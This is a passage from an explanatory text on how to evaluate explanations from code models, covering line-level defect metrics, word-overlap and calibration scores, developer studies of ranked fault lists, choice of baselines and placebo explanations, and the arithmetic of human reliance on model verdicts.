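Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues did not evaluate precision because their aim was to narrow down the code to inspect, not to find the exact lines. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. Line-DP flagged 61% of the defective lines and 47% of the clean ones. In a file where 2% of the lines are defective, precision would be

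(0.61 × 0.02) / (0.61 × 0.02 + 0.47 × 0.98) ≈ 2.6%

About one flagged line in 39 would be defective, compared with one in 50 across the whole file. The tool still excludes about half of the clean code, but a flag on a particular line is almost no evidence that the line is defective.

All these scores also assume that the reference lines are right, but researchers seldom label them by hand. In the Java study, a line counts as defective if a later bug-fixing commit removed or changed it. This rule can mark harmless lines that the developer tidied up in the same commit, and it can't mark missing code. In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues gave professional developers 16 real bugs, two of which required only new lines. The rule would label no existing line for those two, so an explanation that pointed to the exact spot where code was missing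 would get no credit.

A flawed model can also cause poor agreement, as with the invented detector that reacts to the word "legacy". Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) use this to examine whether LineVul, a vulnerability detector, bases its correct predictions on the code that causes the flaw or on bias in the dataset. Used this way, the score helps detector builders find a bad model, but it is weak evidence about the explainer unless a deletion or replacement test has already shown that the highlights are faithful.

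### Overlap with reference texts and programmers' attention

For a written explanation, the reference is a text, and the cheapest comparison counts shared words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the explanation's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises explanations that are too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, a common form of the score is

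ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the explanation + words in the reference)

Neither metric measures whether the explanation is true. A reference for the `strcpy` flaw in the earlier example could be "The copy can overflow the buffer because nothing checks the input length."

| Explanation | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The copy cannot overflow the buffer because the function checks the input length." | No | 0.80 |
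| "Input longer than 16 bytes writes past the end of buf." | Yes | 0.09 |

A developer who believed the explanation with the higher word-overlap score would leave the bug in place. Word overlap can show that a model has learned the style of the reference texts, but a person or a program has to check the explanations against the code to show that they are correct.

Overlap works better as a measure of consistency. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) asks a model for ten separate plans for the same programming problem and compares their steps with a version of ROUGE-L. Plans that differ widely suggest that the model is unsure. This use assumes only that the plans disagree more often when the final program is wrong, so none of them has to be right.

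Researchers can also compare a model's attention weights with what programmers look at. An eye tracker records how long a programmer spends on each line or token, or the researcher asks programmers to select the parts that matter. A rank correlation then measures the agreement between the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a programmer reading `legacy_copy` spends the most time on the `strcpy` call, then on the buffer's declaration, the function's signature and the `puts` call. The detector's attention is highest on the signature, followed by `strcpy`, the declaration and `puts`. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

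This score measures plausibility, not fidelity. Reading time is an ambiguous reference because people linger on code that is confusing or long, as well as on code that matters. Selections are more deliberate, but they reflect what programmers believe they used, which may not be what guided them. Using attention weights as the explanation raises another doubt, because they were less faithful than LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' tests.

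### Calibrated uncertainty for lines and tokens

When a model writes code, a tool can mark the lines most likely to be wrong. The marks can help a developer decide where to look first, but they don't explain why the model wrote a line. The probabilities behind them should be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the lines given a 30% chance of needing an edit do need one.

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested several ways to produce such probabilities. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, solve 1,775 programming problems and ran tests on the solutions. When a solution failed, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, looked for the smallest patch that would pass the tests. If neither model found one, the researchers compared the failed solution with a reference solution where one existed. The lines that differed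 counted as wrong.

Let *pᵢ* be the predicted probability that line *i* needs editing, *oᵢ* the outcome (1 if it does, 0 if not) and *b* the overall share of lines that need editing. The Brier score is the average squared error, and the skill score compares it with always predicting *b*:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

skill = 1 − Brier / [b(1 − b)]

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the predictions into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and measures the gap between predicted and actual frequency in each range. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each range.

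ECE alone can be misleading. Suppose two of ten lines need editing. A tool that gives every line a 20% probability of needing an edit has an ECE of zero, because 20% of the lines do need editing, but a developer can't use it to find those lines. Another tool gives the two lines that need editing 70% and the rest 10%. Its ECE is worse, at 0.14, but its skill score is 0.84, and a developer would prefer it.

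The same thing happened in the experiment. The table gives the results for lines written by GPT-4o. Rescaling adjusts the probabilities with two parameters fitted to labelled examples.

| Source of the probability | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own token probabilities | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreement between repeated solutions | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
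| Line-by-line ratings from a prompted model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads another model's internal state, here that of a Qwen model processing GPT-4o's code. Token probabilities have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but almost no skill, because rescaling pushed nearly all of them towards the average. The probes did best, and even the smaller one worked on code from a much larger model.

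The probes did not transfer well to realistic code. Gros and Devanbu trained them on the other datasets and tested them on tasks from popular GitHub projects. The best skill score for lines written by GPT-4o was 0.08, even after rescaling on examples from those projects. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which make fewer and probably different mistakes. A team that wants to show such probabilities should fit and test them on its own code, with the model it uses.

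*Code Is More Than Text* found that token uncertainty separates correct programs from incorrect ones better when it is measured over code than over comments. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.716 for code tokens and 0.375 for comments. Guessing would score 0.5, so a tool that colours uncertain tokens should probably leave comments out. AUROC only tests the ranking, so a tool with a high score can still display badly wrong percentages.

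### How developers use a ranked list

The metrics for ranked lines assume that developers read down the list and recognise a defect when they reach it. Parnin and Orso tested both assumptions in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), using Tarantula. Tarantula ranks a statement higher if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. It produces the same kind of list, although it is not a machine-learning model.

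In the main experiment, 24 graduate students each had up to 30 minutes to fix a bug in the game Tetris and up to 30 minutes to fix one in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. Half had the ranked list for Tetris, and the other half had it for NanoXML. Students with the list averaged 12:42 on Tetris, compared with 14:14 for those without it, and 20:16 on NanoXML, compared with 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list were significantly faster on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28). This is weak evidence because the researchers selected the group by how well its members had done.

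Students generally jumped around the list instead of reading it in order. In the 22 usable logs, 37% of moves skipped at least one position, and the average jump skipped ten positions. Students changed direction about ten times each. Many had a theory about the bug and searched the list for statements that fitted it, such as those involving rotation in Tetris. Only the weakest students, who solved neither task, went through the statements almost strictly in order.

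The students also did not recognise the defect on sight. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine carried on for another ten minutes on average.

Parnin and Orso then studied ten more students and changed the ranks for some of them. They moved the faulty Tetris statement down from 7th to 35th place and the NanoXML one up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, although with so few people only a very large effect would have shown up. Four students got around the lower Tetris rank by starting from the statement now ranked third, which was in the same function as the faulty one. A metric that counts only the exact line gives no credit for ranking that statement highly.

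Later studies disagree about whether these lists help. Xia and colleagues describe a replication by Xie and others in which the tool seemed to make students slightly worse at finding artificial bugs in programs of at most 500 lines. In their own study, Xia and colleagues asked 36 professionals to each fix four real bugs from large Java projects. They simulated the tools by placing the faulty statement at random in the top five positions of the list or in positions six to ten.

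| Condition | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the top five | 98% | 11.4 minutes |
| Fault in positions six to ten | 94% | 16.4 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26.5 minutes |

All three differences in time were statistically significant. The true benefit may be larger, because the averages leave out failed attempts, which were most common without a list. However, the participants had a failing test but no description of the bug, which makes any hint about its location especially valuable.

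About three quarters of the professionals who had a list visited the first five statements in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. One said that he trusted only the top five. They set breakpoints on the suspicious statements, ran the failing test and inspected the values of variables, rather than recognising the faults on sight.

This evidence favours top-5 accuracy and initial false alarms over recall in the top 20%. The defect that explainer A ranks 18th counts towards its recall, but most of these professionals would have stopped following the ranking long before reaching it. The evidence also gives little reason to expect similar savings from Line-DP, whose median of 16 initial false alarms places the first defect lower than any position Xia and colleagues tested. Defect prediction is also harder because the developer receives a highlighted line but no failing test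 to check it with.

Developers also have to understand what is wrong with a line once they find it. Many of Parnin and Orso's students wanted to know why a statement was on the list, and some asked to see the values of variables while the program ran. Every ranking metric gives the same score to two explanations that highlight the same line, even if only one of them describes the fault.

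## Choosing the baseline

Only a study with developers can show whether it helps them to read why a line looks suspicious. Its result depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what developers see in the comparison condition. Most of the studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed had no baseline, and the possible baselines answer quite different questions. Suppose a vulnerability detector flags the `legacy_copy` function from the earlier example and explains its warning. A researcher could compare this with any of the following:

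| What developers get in the comparison condition | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The code alone | Whether the whole tool helps, including its prediction |
| The prediction without an explanation | Whether adding the explanation helps |
| The prediction and a placebo explanation of equal size | Whether the explanation's content helps, or only the presence of extra material |
| The prediction and a simpler explanation, such as a highlight on every call to a known risky function | Whether the more elaborate explainer is worth its cost |
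| Their usual tool, such as a program that checks code against fixed rules | Whether a team should switch tools |
| A general-purpose language model that they can ask about the warning | Whether a specialised explainer improves on an assistant they already have |

### Why "explanation against nothing" misleads

A comparison between an explained prediction and no tool at all mixes two effects. With *A* as the developers' accuracy in each condition,

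A(explained) − A(alone) = [A(prediction) − A(alone)] + [A(explained) − A(prediction)]

The first bracket is the value of the prediction, and the second is the value of the explanation. A study that measures only the left side attributes both values to the explanation.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, measured every term. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 500 online purchases in each condition. Two conditions used fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The design would work equally well for code.

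| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 79.2 seconds |
| Data and the model's risk score | 82.2% | 51.3 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 57.7 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP) | 81.9% | 67.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (another explainer) | 80.9% | 65.6 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 56.3 seconds |
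| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 62.2 seconds |

Compared with the data alone, the risk score and LIME together added 6.6 points of accuracy and saved 21.5 seconds per decision. The score alone added 5.6 points, and the analysts took 6.4 seconds longer when LIME was added to it. LIME's extra point of accuracy is not statistically significant, and random features added half a point. Overall, the real explanations made the analysts significantly slower without making them more accurate.

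All three analysts started with the data alone, then had the score, and saw the fake explanations last. Practice may have helped them in the later conditions, so the score's true benefit could be smaller than it looks.

Amarasinghe and colleagues point out a flaw in the baseline of an earlier test of SHAP with five anaesthetists. The test compared doctors who received warnings with explanations to doctors who received no warnings, so it could show that the whole system helped but not whether the explanations contributed.

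The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 participants to accept or reject code changes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants agreed with the model in 66.7% of cases when they saw only its recommendation, 89.2% when they also saw its review comments, and 77.5% when they saw explanations inside the code as well. The recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so higher agreement also meant higher accuracy. The explanations inside the code therefore look helpful compared with the recommendation alone but harmful compared with the comments, though neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

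### Prediction only: the Vul-RAG study

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a prediction-only baseline with programmers. Their detector, Vul-RAG, retrieves descriptions of similar known vulnerabilities, including their causes and fixes, and GPT-4 uses these descriptions to decide whether new code has the same problem.

Six participants with three to five years of experience in C or C++ each judged ten pieces of code from the Linux kernel. They saw only the detector's label for five pieces, and both the label and the retrieved knowledge for the other five. Half the participants had the knowledge for the first five pieces and half for the last five, so neither condition had easier code. Accuracy was 60% with labels alone and 77% with labels plus knowledge.

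Participants saw the predicted label in both conditions, so it cannot explain the 17-point difference. The difference may come from the content of the knowledge, the mere presence of an explanation, or any extra time participants spent on the code. The knowledge describes earlier vulnerabilities rather than GPT-4's reasons, so the study tests only whether that information is useful.

The ten cases were sensibly chosen because they included both real vulnerabilities and false alarms. The detector had labelled all of them vulnerable, so participants could not get every answer right by agreeing with it. However, the study cannot show whether the knowledge helps when the detector misses a vulnerability.

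Six people are too few to establish that there is a benefit, let alone its size. Each condition had 30 judgements, so 60% and 77% correspond to 18 and 23 correct answers. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +40 points, but they are not, because each person made ten of them. A simple alternative is a sign test, which counts how many participants did better with the knowledge. The p-value would be 0.03 if all six did better, but 0.22 if five did better and one did worse, which is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Du and colleagues report no significance test.

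The result also depends on a weak detector, Vul-RAG, which was right on only 61% of the code in its own benchmark. With a more accurate detector, developers would probably do better with labels alone, leaving less room for an explanation to help.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation can change behaviour even if nobody learns anything from it. A developer may look at the code for longer because there is something to read, or feel more confident because the tool appears to have reasons. A placebo explanation keeps these effects but removes the information. But most of the experiments covered by *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) used a baseline with no explanation.

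Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, provide a good model for writing placebo explanations. They taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, participants saw the correct answer with a real explanation, a placebo or no explanation. In one case the correct age was 70. The real explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. The placebo was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run, which participants could already tell from the answer.

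In a later test without help, participants' average error was 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanations. Errors were significantly smaller after real explanations than after placebos, while placebos and no explanations were statistically equivalent. The difference in error between real explanations and none was not quite significant, but the difference in the bonus participants earned was. Participants were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were real or placebos.

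Placebos can also improve performance temporarily. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers taught chess tactics with explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" and placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous". During practice, people given placebos scored significantly higher than people given no explanations. This advantage disappeared in the later test, where only the real explanations beat the placebos. If the researchers had stopped after practice and used only a no-explanation baseline, they could have credited the explanations' content with an effect that placebos also produce.

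A placebo for a code model depends on the form of the explanation. Suppose that the detector really does react to the `strcpy` call in `legacy_copy`. These two sentences have the same length and opening:

- **Real:** "The detector flagged this function because `strcpy` copies the input into `buf` without checking its length."
- **Placebo:** "The detector flagged this function because its analysis of the code indicated that it is vulnerable."

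A researcher can create random explanations by highlighting the same number of tokens elsewhere in the function, or by shuffling feature scores between the features. Unlike an empty sentence, these explanations can mislead. A highlight on harmless code draws attention away from the bug, so developers could do better with real highlights only because the random ones made them do worse.

Researchers disagree about whether random explanations make a fair baseline. Shymanski and colleagues consider them generally inappropriate, while *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) suggests them in its checklist for studies that compare explanations. A good compromise is to include a prediction-only condition as well. If developers do worse with random highlights than with none, the researcher knows the random ones caused harm.

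*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any text to read. It found that having text to read raised confidence regardless of the content, while real explanations did not improve accuracy. The task was energy forecasting and the judges were language models, so the result is weak evidence about developers. In a study of code, an explanation written for a different function may not work as a placebo, because a developer will notice if it mentions a variable that does not exist.

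Participants may also notice that other placebo explanations are not real. The fraud analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, although their decisions were about as accurate as with real explanations. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end whether the explanations made sense, and report the answers for each condition.

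Placebo explanations are hard to find in studies with programmers. Neither the Vul-RAG study nor the code review experiment had one. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) notes that software engineering researchers had rarely investigated placebo effects. It describes one exception, a study of 12 practitioners who had supposedly influenced an automatically generated solution through their own decisions. That study attributed a 68% rise in their ratings of the solution to a placebo effect.

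Parnin and Orso's second experiment comes closest to a placebo control among the debugging studies, since only the position of the faulty statement in the ranked list differed between students.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without AI-written comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the code the programmers adopted. But the study had no control condition with empty comments, such as "This line performs the next step", so it cannot show whether the programmers responded to the comments' content or just to their presence.

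### Matching text, highlighting and reading time

A placebo is useful only if it resembles the real explanation in everything except content. Text length is the easiest property to match. In the code review experiment, the review comments averaged 320 words and the explanations inside the code added another 473, compared with a single accept-or-reject verdict in the simplest condition. A placebo could keep the number, headings and length of the comments but replace each reason with a restatement of the verdict. The researcher should match length for each code change, not just on average, because complicated changes probably get longer explanations.

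Random highlights should cover the same number of lines or tokens as the real ones and use the same colours, as in one experiment on code completion. They should also fall on similar kinds of code. If the real highlights mark function calls and conditions while the random ones mark brackets and blank lines, participants will quickly notice which are fake.

How to treat reading time depends on the question. A team deciding whether to show explanations should count reading time against them, because its developers will have to spend that time. A researcher who wants to know whether the content helps should give both groups the same opportunity to read. In the chess study, the groups did not have this. The screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations could move sooner and with fewer interruptions.

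Researchers should also record whether participants open the explanations. Gao and colleagues showed the explanations inside the code only when a participant moved the pointer over a highlight. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the comments and these explanations would take about 3.3 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of only 2.8 minutes on each change, including the time to read the code. Many therefore cannot have read everything. A log of which explanations they opened would help researchers distinguish an unhelpful explanation from one that nobody read.

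Participants' expectations can differ between conditions even when the screens match. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI system was helping them, although the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) proposes that researchers control for how they describe a system. If one group hears about "our new explainable assistant" and the other about "the baseline", part of any difference in their results may come from those descriptions.

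### Simpler explainers and usual tools

*HiLDe* (2025) shows how to build a fair version of a developer's usual tool. HiLDe is a code-completion assistant that highlights where the model was uncertain and offers local alternatives there. Its baseline imitates GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, by offering up to five complete alternatives. Both assistants use the same model, so neither has an advantage in code quality. The researchers called them Assistant-1 and Assistant-2 to reduce bias, and varied which one participants used first. However, HiLDe differs from the baseline in both its highlights and its alternatives, so the comparison cannot show which one made a difference.

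A fair baseline also has to include any facts the new tool reveals incidentally. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave half of their 12 developers five generated patches for each bug, only one of which was correct. All five patches changed the same line, which revealed the bug's location, so the researchers told the other group which line was faulty. The developers with patches did not produce more correct fixes or work faster. If the other group had received only the failing tests, the patches might have looked useful just because they showed where the bug was.

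The same reasoning applies to a new explainer. A text search for risky C functions would highlight the `strcpy` call in `legacy_copy` with almost no computation. If developers do as well with those highlights as with SHAP's, a team has little reason to run the model as many times as SHAP requires.

### A general-purpose language model as the baseline

By late 2026, many developers can paste a warning or an agent's log into an assistant and ask what went wrong. A specialised explanation has to improve on that answer to be worth building. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) made this comparison for failed runs of a GPT-4 coding agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Joshi's system classifies each failure, then produces a diagram of the run, a written explanation and recommended fixes.

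The study had 20 participants: ten software developers and ten people in roles such as product management and design. Each person saw one failure as a raw trajectory, one as a raw trajectory with an explanation from a language model of their choice, and one through the structured system. Everyone prompted the language model with "Explain why this agent failed and how to fix it".

| Measure | Raw trajectory | Ordinary language model | Structured system |
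|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause identified, technical participants | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause identified, non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Time to understand, technical participants | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Quality of proposed fix (1 to 5), technical participants | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

For the technical participants, the structured system had a 47-point advantage over the raw trajectory. An ordinary explanation accounted for 26 of those points, and the structured system added the other 21. Without the ordinary explanation as a baseline, the system's benefit would have appeared more than twice as large. The 21 points don't measure the effect of structure alone, because the system also added a diagram and recommendations, and participants used different language models for the ordinary explanation.

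The study has serious weaknesses. The system's output already states the cause and the fix, so participants could score well by repeating it. A better test would include failures that the system had misclassified and measure whether participants noticed. The 32 failures that Joshi collected should include some, since the classifier was right on only 26 of them.

Each person also saw only one failure per condition, so each result for the technical group comes from ten attempts. Joshi randomised the order of the conditions but does not describe rotating the failures between them, so one condition may have had easier failures. A score of 42% would be impossible with ten right-or-wrong answers, so participants must have received partial credit, but the paper does not explain how.

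The paper's failure counts are inconsistent too. Its table lists one planning failure out of 32, or about 3%, but its discussion gives 43.8%. That percentage equals 14 out of 32, and 14 is the number of failures outside the largest category, so the 43.8% may include all of them. The error does not directly affect the participants' scores, but it is a reason to treat the paper's other numbers with caution.

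The ordinary explanations would probably be better with the models of December 2026, which could shrink the 21-point gap. But agents now also work on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and their trajectories are much longer than those from HumanEval, so a good summary may be more useful. Joshi's results cannot show which change matters more.

### Comparing two explanations of equal size

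An active control gives the comparison group a real explanation of another kind. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* used this design with 971 first-year students, far more than in the developer studies above. The explanations described short C programs rather than a model's reasons, but the design would also work for comparing two explainers.

For each of two programs, students saw three explanations by GPT-4o. In the diverse condition, one explanation covered what the code does, another the concept behind it and the third its goal. In the generic condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same general prompt three times. Both groups had the same number of explanations in the same layout, but the diverse explanations had informative headings such as "Explaining the Concept", while the generic ones were only numbered.

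Students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open-ended question about each program. The open-ended results for the three programs were:

| Program | Correct with diverse explanations | Correct with generic explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum an array | 47.9% | 40.2% | 7.7 points |
| Randomise a string | 65.8% | 57.7% | 8.1 points |
| Count characters | 70.1% | 62.4% | 7.7 points |

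The effect of diverse explanations was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095, or about 0.03 uncorrected). The consistency across programs is encouraging, but the same students contributed to more than one row, so the three rows are not independent. Multiple-choice scores did not differ significantly, but they ranged from 88% to 95%, which left little room for improvement. Students rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally helpful.

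The study had no group without explanations, so it can test whether variety helps more than repetition, but not whether either kind of explanation helps at all. Differences between two kinds of explanation are usually smaller than the difference between an explanation and none, so detecting them takes many more participants. With one answer per person, a researcher would need about 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 47.7%. Few studies of professional developers have close to that many participants, so a small study that finds no difference between two explainers is not evidence that they are equally good.

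## Choosing what to measure: correct decisions, reliance, time and opinion

The choice of what to measure, like the choice of baseline, can reverse a study's result. In the same study, an explanation can raise developers' trust, leave their accuracy unchanged and make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

| Outcome | How researchers record it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
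| Correctness | Compare each verdict with a known answer, or run tests on the code | Whether the work improved | Gains on some cases that cancel losses on others |
| Agreement | Count the decisions that match the model's | Whether the explanation persuades people | Whether they should have been persuaded |
| Overreliance and underreliance | Count the wrong answers that people follow and the right ones they reject | How people handle the model's errors and successes | Nothing about errors, if the model makes too few in the study |
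| Time | Log when each task starts and ends | What the explanation costs or saves | Whether people saved time by not checking |
| Edits | Compare the suggested code with the final code | How much of a suggestion people kept | Whether the code they kept is correct |
| Workload | Ask how demanding the task felt | Whether the tool makes work feel easier | Whether people thought hard enough |
| Trust | Use a questionnaire | People's attitude to the tool | What they do, and whether the tool deserves the trust |
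| Perceived usefulness | Ask for a rating | Whether people want the explanation | Whether it helped them |

### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a vulnerability detector labels 20 functions as either vulnerable or safe and is right on 14. Without explanations, a developer follows 11 of the 14 right verdicts and 3 of the 6 wrong ones. With explanations, the developer follows every verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer.

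| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 11 of 14 (79%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Wrong verdicts followed (overreliance) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Right verdicts rejected (underreliance) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| Agreement with the detector | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Correct decisions | 11 + 3 = 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 + 0 = 14 of 20 (70%) |

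A study that measured only overall accuracy would find no effect, even though the developer no longer catches any of the detector's errors. If it included only the detector's 14 correct verdicts, it would report a gain in accuracy from 79% to 100%.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* the share of right answers that the developer follows, and *o* the share of wrong answers that the developer follows. For yes-or-no verdicts,

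accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

change in accuracy = p × (change in a) − (1 − p) × (change in o)

In the example, the developer gains 0.7 × 0.214 = 0.15 on right verdicts and loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on wrong ones. The balance depends on how often the detector is right. The same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 76% to 90% if the detector were right 90% of the time, but lower it from 64% to 50% if the detector were right half the time. A paper that reports *a* and *o* separately lets a team redo this calculation for its own tool. The result will be approximate, because developers may follow a model less readily once they notice how often it is wrong.

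Agreement alone is a poor measure of accuracy. In the example without explanations, the developer agrees with 14 of the 20 verdicts. Accuracy would be 100% if those were the 14 correct verdicts, but only 40% if they included all six wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a similar case in which a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

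It also helps to separate how often people follow the model from how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes. In a simplified version applied to the example, someone who followed 70% of the verdicts at random would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The developer without explanations was right in 70%, so telling good verdicts from bad ones added 12 percentage points. With explanations the developer also scores 70%, but only by accepting every verdict, so the developer's own judgement adds nothing to the score.

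### What experiments outside software have found

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases where the model was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. The baseline showed the model's answer and its confidence.

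On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with this baseline and 88% when highlights also explained the model's answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. For the book reviews, accuracy was about 5% higher even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes on their own.

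Later experiments with written explanations raise the same concern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the model more often when its output came with an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases when the model was wrong. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a gain in appropriate reliance of 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations made people more likely to follow advice by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at spotting errors.

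On average, adding explanations to predictions improves accuracy only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with predictions and explanations than with no help, but only 0.09 better than with predictions alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over predictions alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where the standard deviation was about five or six points, an effect of 0.09 would be roughly half a point of accuracy. A study that measures only overall accuracy will usually be too small to detect that difference, but changes in *a* and *o* can be much larger.

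Researchers should also report how accurate the model is by itself. In one of the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues list, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. In an exploratory analysis, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation, but this does not show that the explanations caused the gains.

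One possible reason for these disappointing results is that participants often never learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies. Participants working with the AI tended to do better than either did alone when they received both explanations and feedback on their answers, but worse than the better of the two when they received explanations without feedback. This comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. Developers often get feedback from tests, so a code study that withholds feedback may underestimate how much they can learn from explanations.

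### Recording the first decision

Counting how often people follow wrong answers can overstate reliance. A developer who already thought a function was safe hasn't relied on the detector when it wrongly calls the function safe too. Many researchers therefore ask participants for a decision before showing the model's answer, then let them revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

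Only cases in which the first decision differs from the model's can reveal reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Two measures use these cases:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

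Suppose the developer without explanations had given a first verdict on each of the 20 functions:

| First verdict | Detector's verdict | Functions | Final verdict matches the detector's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |

Relative AI reliance is 3/6, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%. The detector misled the developer only once, but overreliance is 50% if it means ending up with the detector's wrong verdict, because the developer did so on three of the six functions the detector got wrong. Overreliance is 25% if it counts only cases where the developer abandoned a correct first verdict, and 10% under Raees and Papangelis's formula, which divides those cases by all ten initial disagreements. Readers comparing overreliance between papers have to check which definition each one uses.

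The two-step procedure can also change the behaviour it measures. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people did best when they had to decide before seeing the advice. Developers normally see a warning before they have studied the code, so a study that asks for a first verdict may find less overreliance than the tool would cause in practice. To avoid this, researchers can show the warning immediately and estimate first decisions from a separate group that works without the tool.

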